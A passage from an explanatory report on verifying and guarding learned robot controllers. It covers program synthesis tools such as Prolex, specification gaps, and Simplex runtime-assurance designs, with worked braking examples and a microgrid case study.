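One example is a program that stacks blocks on a base block. At the start, every block has a clear top. On each pass, the program picks a clear block other than the one at the top of the stack, and a neural controller places it on the stack. The proof that every block ends up in the stack uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Here, the invariant is that every block is either in the stack or has a clear top. The loop ends when the only clear block is the one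 at the top of the stack. All the others then have something on top of them, so by the invariant they must be in the stack.

This argument covers any number of blocks, although the demonstrations used only a few. The formulas also belong to a class for which an algorithm can always decide whether the argument is valid, whereas no algorithm can always decide reachability for many hybrid systems.

The argument assumes that the controller puts each block on the stack and disturbs nothing else. Proving this takes reachability analysis, where oversized sets cause trouble. Zhu's group therefore uses the verifier during training. In its VEL method, the verifier computes the reachable set for a candidate controller, and the training then adjusts the controller to remove any overlap with the unsafe states, even overlap that exists only because the computed set is too large. The resulting controller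 is one the verifier can handle, much like the ARCH-COMP robot whose designers trained it for robustness.

For tasks that never end, such as a patrol, Wang and Zhu's *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks* (2025) splits each task into short subtasks and verifies a controller for each. The proof shows that every controller finishes in a state from which the next can safely start, so the robot can repeat the cycle indefinitely.

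### Household robots at Texas

The FMitF project at the University of Texas at Austin, award 2319471, pairs Isil Dillig, who works on program synthesis, with the roboticist Joydeep Biswas. A person demonstrates a chore, and a tool called Prolex writes a program that does the same chore in other homes. Unlike RoboScribe, Prolex starts with skills people have already defined, such as going to a place or picking up an object.

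*Program Synthesis for Robot Learning from Demonstrations (LfD)* (Dillig and Patton, 2024) outlines the method, called Prolex. Prolex turns each demonstration into a string of action types and finds a regular expression for it, a compact pattern built from choices and repetitions. Choices in the pattern become "if" statements in the program, and repetitions become loops. The result is a program outline with details missing. Prolex then uses a language model to choose which details to try first. For example, if the chore involves beds and sheets, pillows are more likely to matter than coffee cups. Prolex also discards a half-finished program as soon as its pattern can no longer match the demonstrations.

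These patterns and the rule for discarding programs came from the formal methods side of the project, and the problem came from robotics. It is hard because a home may hold thousands of objects and a chore may need several loops. In a draft titled *Program Synthesis for Robot Learning from Demonstrations*, the team reported that Prolex completed 80% of 120 household tasks within two minutes each. *Programming-by-Demonstration for Long-Horizon Robot Tasks* (Patton, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) compared Prolex with CVC5, a general synthesis tool, which solved 25% even when the researchers gave it the correct outline. A method based on a language model solved none, but that comparison is about three years old and a poor guide to current models.

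Patton and colleagues show that every program Prolex returns is consistent with all the demonstrations. This narrow guarantee does not ensure that the program is safe, or that it will do what the person would have done in every home.

### Too many variables

The standard objection to synthesis is that it scales badly. Traditional methods divide the range of each variable into cells and search over all the combinations. With ten cells per variable, a braking problem with two variables has 100 combinations, the 12-variable quadrotor has a trillion, and the 88-variable five-block tower has 10⁸⁸. Cui and colleagues attribute traditional synthesis's struggles with complex robots to this growth.

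Their method learns a few relevant facts instead of dividing up the whole space. RoboScribe needed an average of only 4.4 refinements for the tower and no more than 5.6 for any task. In the FMitF project, the researchers plan to apply the same thinking to proofs. In NSF's abstract, they propose to verify each component separately and infer from the results that the whole program is correct. They also plan to test the method on real robots that pack and assemble goods.

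This answer is convincing for the program's logic, but less so for the neural controllers. RoboScribe's controllers have two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, which is within the range that ARCH-COMP's tools can sometimes handle. The physics is harder, because forces change abruptly when a gripper touches a block. VEL also needs a known model of the robot's surroundings, and Zhu acknowledges that an accurate one is often difficult to obtain. His group's VELM method learns the equations from data instead, but its guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

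### The wrong specification

A synthesized controller satisfies its specification, but it may do so in a way nobody wanted. For example, the robot near the wall would satisfy its barrier condition by never moving.

The tower task shows how easily a gap can arise. Its specification requires every block to be at its target and the gripper to be above the top block. Without the gripper requirement, a robot that held the last block in place forever would count as a success. The full specification still doesn't restrict what happens along the way, so an arm that swept a cup off the table could pass. A run also ends as soon as the goal holds, so a tower that collapsed a second later would pass.

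Zhu's main reply is that people can read the program and notice such mistakes. In the pushing task, for example, RoboScribe learned the subgoal that the gripper, the block and the target should line up, which an engineer can easily check. But in one of five trials it learned a more complicated, three-part condition, because a poorly trained controller had sometimes pushed the block most of the way and then moved away. Cui and colleagues concede that such conditions are harder to interpret.

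Another approach is to let people state requirements in ordinary language. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), a language model translates a written requirement into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually happen. A person checks the translation before a tool called Dionysos computes the controller. The check can catch a bad translation, but the proof still won't cover a requirement that someone forgot to write down.

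## Guarding an unverified controller while it runs

A verification tool may return "unknown" for the delivery drone's network, and synthesis may fail because the drone has too many variables. An engineer can still let the network fly the drone if a trustworthy controller is ready to take over. Runtime assurance means monitoring a controller while it runs and overriding it when the system would otherwise become unsafe. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still recommends it for systems with learned components because realistic ones cannot yet be completely verified.

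### Two controllers and a switch

The advanced controller in a Simplex system performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The baseline controller performs worse, but engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe when it starts from any of a known set of states. A decision module chooses between them once every control period. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) repeats a comparison with a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and a second set of brakes, and where the student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in.

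A baseline controller can be very simple. The one in Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

The decision module has to check whether the next state is recoverable, meaning that the baseline controller could take over there and keep the machine safe from then on. Checking only whether the next state is safe isn't enough. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out that physical systems have inertia, so even in a safe state it may be too late to avoid an unsafe one.

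The designers therefore have to prove that whenever the switching rule leaves the advanced controller in charge for another period, the machine stays safe during that period and ends it in a recoverable state. If the machine starts in a recoverable state, it then stays safe indefinitely, because the baseline controller can always take over in time.

The safety proof doesn't have to cover the advanced controller, which may be badly trained or even under an attacker's control. It doesn't have to cover the rule for handing control back either, because the switching test applies again as soon as the advanced controller resumes control.

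### The switching test worked by hand

In an example with invented numbers, a robot moves towards a wall at 4 metres per second. It can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and at worst the advanced controller accelerates it at the same rate. The decision module acts every 0.1 seconds.

In one more period of full acceleration, the robot covers 4 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.41 metres and reaches 4.2 metres per second. The baseline controller, which brakes as hard as it can, then needs 4.2²/(2 × 2) = 4.41 metres to stop. The advanced controller may therefore continue only if the wall is more than 4.82 metres away.

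- At 5 metres, the robot would have 4.59 metres left after the period, so the advanced controller may continue.
- At 4.5 metres, it would have only 4.09 metres left, so the baseline controller must take over now. It stops the robot in 4 metres, half a metre from the wall.

This test assumes the worst possible command. A decision module that checks the actual command can intervene less often. If the advanced controller is already braking fully at 4.5 metres, the robot covers 0.39 metres in the next period and needs another 3.61 metres to stop. The total is 4 metres, so the module does not need to intervene.

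Handing control back to the advanced controller takes more care. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the baseline controller in the traditional design keeps control permanently after a switch. But a rule that returns control as soon as the test passes can make the system chatter, or switch rapidly between the two controllers. A robot that has just stopped needs only 2 centimetres of free space to pass the test for one period, so the advanced controller could regain control, accelerate and lose it again almost immediately. Designers can instead require enough room for several periods. For ten periods of full acceleration, the stopped robot would need 2 metres.

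### A switching rule for a small power grid

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) is the one runtime assurance paper from Stony Brook University with a documented link to FMitF. It acknowledges five NSF grants, including number 1918225. The same number appears on *SpecNFS*, a dataset for extracting formal models from the written specification of a network file system. The State University of New York (SUNY) lists an FMitF grant for verifying that file system's protocol, with Scott Smolka, who co-wrote the microgrid paper, as a co-investigator.

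Grant 1918225 is therefore almost certainly an FMitF award, but NSF awarded it for work on file systems. SUNY also lists a microgrid grant from another NSF programme, the Convergence Accelerator, and that grant is more likely to be the main source of funding for this work.

A microgrid is a small electricity network that has its own power sources and can run with or without a connection to the main grid. Its equations are too complicated for the hand calculation above, so Damare and colleagues derive the switching test automatically from a barrier certificate *h* for the baseline controller.

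The decision module uses a Taylor expansion to estimate *h* one period ahead from its present value, its rate of change and higher derivatives. It then subtracts the largest possible error. If the result is zero or less, the baseline controller takes over. It also takes over if any variable might leave its permitted range during the period, because the error bound holds only within those ranges.

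The same method works for the robot, with *h* = *d* − *v*²/4. At 5 metres from the wall, *h* is 1 metre. Under full acceleration *h* falls at 8 metres per second, so its estimated value at the end of the period is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The error is at most 0.02, so *h* will be at least 0.18 and the advanced controller may continue. At 4.5 metres the same calculation gives −0.32, so the advanced controller must yield.

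The computationally intensive mathematics is done before the system runs. During operation, the decision module mainly evaluates polynomials, and the certificates in the microgrid study had 41 to 92 terms.

The team tested the design in a detailed real-time simulation of a microgrid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery, in three combinations. The solar panels' output voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 volts, and the control period was 3.2 milliseconds. The advanced controller was a neural network with four hidden layers of 128 neurons, and the baseline was a droop controller, which is traditional in power systems.

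To measure how early the test intervenes, the team used a dummy advanced controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, control switched after 127.4 control periods on average, and the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2. The switch came about three periods, or 9 milliseconds, before a violation.

In ordinary use, the guard did not reduce performance. With only the solar panels connected, the neural network brought the voltage close to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the baseline, and the switching test never triggered a switch in the 100 comparison runs.

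The team then searched 100,000 initial states per combination for ones from which the network would fail, and found eight, six and five. The network alone violated the voltage limit from all of these states, while the Simplex system did so from none. The network also trained further while the baseline was in control. When the rule for returning control used a lookahead of three or four periods, the retrained network no longer failed from any of these states, even on its own. With a lookahead of two periods, it still failed from some.

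In these experiments the battery never changed between charging and discharging. The extended version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2025), covers plants that change mode and plants whose equations are known only within an error bound. On average, switches still came a few control periods before a violation. NSF's record for this version lists awards 1954837, 2134840 and 2040599, none of which is confirmed as an FMitF award. The records for the Stony Brook designs described next list no awards outside these three.

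### Doing without a proven baseline

A baseline controller that is proven safe can be hard to build when the plant is nonlinear. In Black-Box Simplex, Mehmood and colleagues replace that proof with a check at every step. The baseline controller proposes a plan made up of the advanced controller's next command followed by commands meant to bring the system to safety. The decision module tests the plan on a model of the plant. If the plan keeps the system safe forever, the module stores it and carries out its first command. Otherwise, the system continues with the last plan that passed.

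The safety proof holds even if both controllers are wrong, as long as the initial plan is safe and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one.

In one simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. The decision module rejected ten plans, and all the robots arrived while staying at least 1.724 units apart, just above the required 1.7. In another, F-16 aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle, and neural networks based on a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft served as the baseline. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex kept all three at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. It also kept 15 aircraft just over 1,500 feet apart.

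Both systems kept four aircraft safe. The networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet and changed their routes much less. Checking each plan precisely can therefore reduce interference as well as improve safety.

This version uses one decision module for the whole group. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2021), each machine instead runs its own Simplex system, and the group is safe if every local system is safe. The team tested this on flocks that must avoid collisions and on ground rovers driving through waypoints.

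### Guards that intervene too much

A decision module that always chooses the baseline controller is safe but useless, because the unverified controller never runs. In *Forward Invariance-Based Hybrid Control Using Uncertified Controllers*, Wintz and Sanfelice criticise the barrier-based design as excessively conservative. Its error bounds use the fastest rate of change possible anywhere in the permitted region, even where the system changes much more slowly.

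The three-period result is a good answer for the microgrid, where the voltage stays in a narrow band. It is less relevant to a car, whose worst case differs greatly between a motorway and a car park. Wintz and Sanfelice instead let engineers set margins that vary with the state, and their supervisor need not intervene near the boundary if the system is moving away from it fast enough. They also give conditions that guarantee a minimum time between switches. But their proof assumes that the supervisor can switch at any instant, whereas Damare and colleagues account for what happens between decisions.

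A weak baseline controller also restricts a system, because the advanced controller may only go where the baseline can recover. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) therefore give a mobile robot several baseline controllers and choose between them as conditions change, which widens the region in which the advanced controller may operate.

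Even a well-timed intervention can keep a robot from finishing its task. If the baseline controller can only brake, the robot stops in front of an obstacle it could have driven around. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a planner. When the learned controller proposes an unsafe move, the planner searches for a short route that makes progress and from which the robot could still brake safely at each step. If the planner finds none, the robot brakes.

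On 13 simulated benchmarks, this method intervened 76% less often and earned 29% higher rewards than ordinary shielding, which always falls back on the simple backup. Biswas and his co-author Isil Dillig also lead the FMitF project on household robots at Texas, but that does not necessarily mean FMitF paid for this work.

### Faulty sensors and wrong models

The decision module depends on an accurate measurement of the machine's position. If the robot's sensor reads 5 metres when the wall is 4.8 metres away, the module's test passes. After a period of full acceleration, the robot has 4.39 metres left but needs 4.41 to stop, so it hits the wall even though every part of the system worked as designed.

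When engineers can bound the error, they can include it in the test. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven robots by running reachability analysis from a range of possible positions and speeds, which widened the safety margin. Musau and colleagues used a similar calculation on one-tenth-scale cars, in simulation and on hardware, with fixed obstacles and other moving cars. They assumed that another car would keep its speed and direction for the short time the calculation covers, which can be wrong if that car swerves.

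(Taylor Johnson of the Vanderbilt tool-building project is a co-author, but a link to FMitF money is unconfirmed.)

Error bounds don't help much when a camera misses an obstacle completely. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception and lets the learned and safety parts cooperate. Such designs are based on the premise that different algorithms or types of sensor are less likely to fail in the same way. That reduces the risk, but two sensors could still miss the same object.

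The model of the plant can also be wrong. For the microgrid, the voltages predicted by the equations differed from the simulator's by at most 0.21%, but the simulator is itself a model, so this is little evidence of how well the equations match a real grid. The 2025 extension handles differences between the model and the plant if engineers know how large they can be.

Another option is to learn the equations from data, as Zhu's VELM method does, and accept a probabilistic guarantee. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) bounds the total risk by adding up the risk allowed at each step. If each step is allowed a risk of one in 10,000, for example, the bound reaches 10% after 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds at ten decisions a second.

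### Finishing the check in time

A safety check is useful only if it finishes before the next decision. For the seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues checked a plan with disturbances in about 2 milliseconds on a laptop, within the robots' time step of 300 milliseconds.

Deadlines are harder to meet with the aircraft. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could cover only about the next seven seconds of flight in each two-second decision period, but a straight flight across the circle takes almost two minutes. Faster code or several processors would help, but this version might well miss its deadlines in a real aircraft.

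Black-Box Simplex remains safe when that happens because the decision module abandons the check and follows the stored plan, but the advanced controller loses control unnecessarily. The planner in Banerjee and colleagues' method has a similar limit, since its computation grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. They report that a short horizon is enough in practice.

A slow advanced controller is less of a problem. In the microgrid tests, the neural network ran on an off-campus computer, and each exchange with it took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than the control period. Its commands arrived one period late, but the decision module checked each command against the current state before using it.

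### Tasks with no safe fallback

Everything above assumes that the machine has somewhere safe to go. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over and stop, and that a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site. Fast aircraft cannot stop, so their fallback is to fly in circles that do not cross, which gives people time to intervene. The mathematics allows them to circle forever, although fuel limits how long real aircraft can do so.

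For some tasks, even a temporary fallback is hard to define. Phan and colleagues tested their design on an artificial pancreas, a device that controls a patient's insulin. The patient's body keeps changing whatever the device does, so the device can't stop and wait safely, as a car can by parking at the roadside. The baseline controller has to keep treating the patient safely, so designing it means solving much of the original problem.

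Unexpected events can also remove a fallback that existed a moment earlier. If a box falls 3 metres in front of a robot moving at 4 metres per second, the robot needs 4 metres to stop, so no switching rule can prevent the collision by braking. Even if it could brake the instant the box appeared, the robot would always have to stay below about 3.4 metres per second to stop in time.
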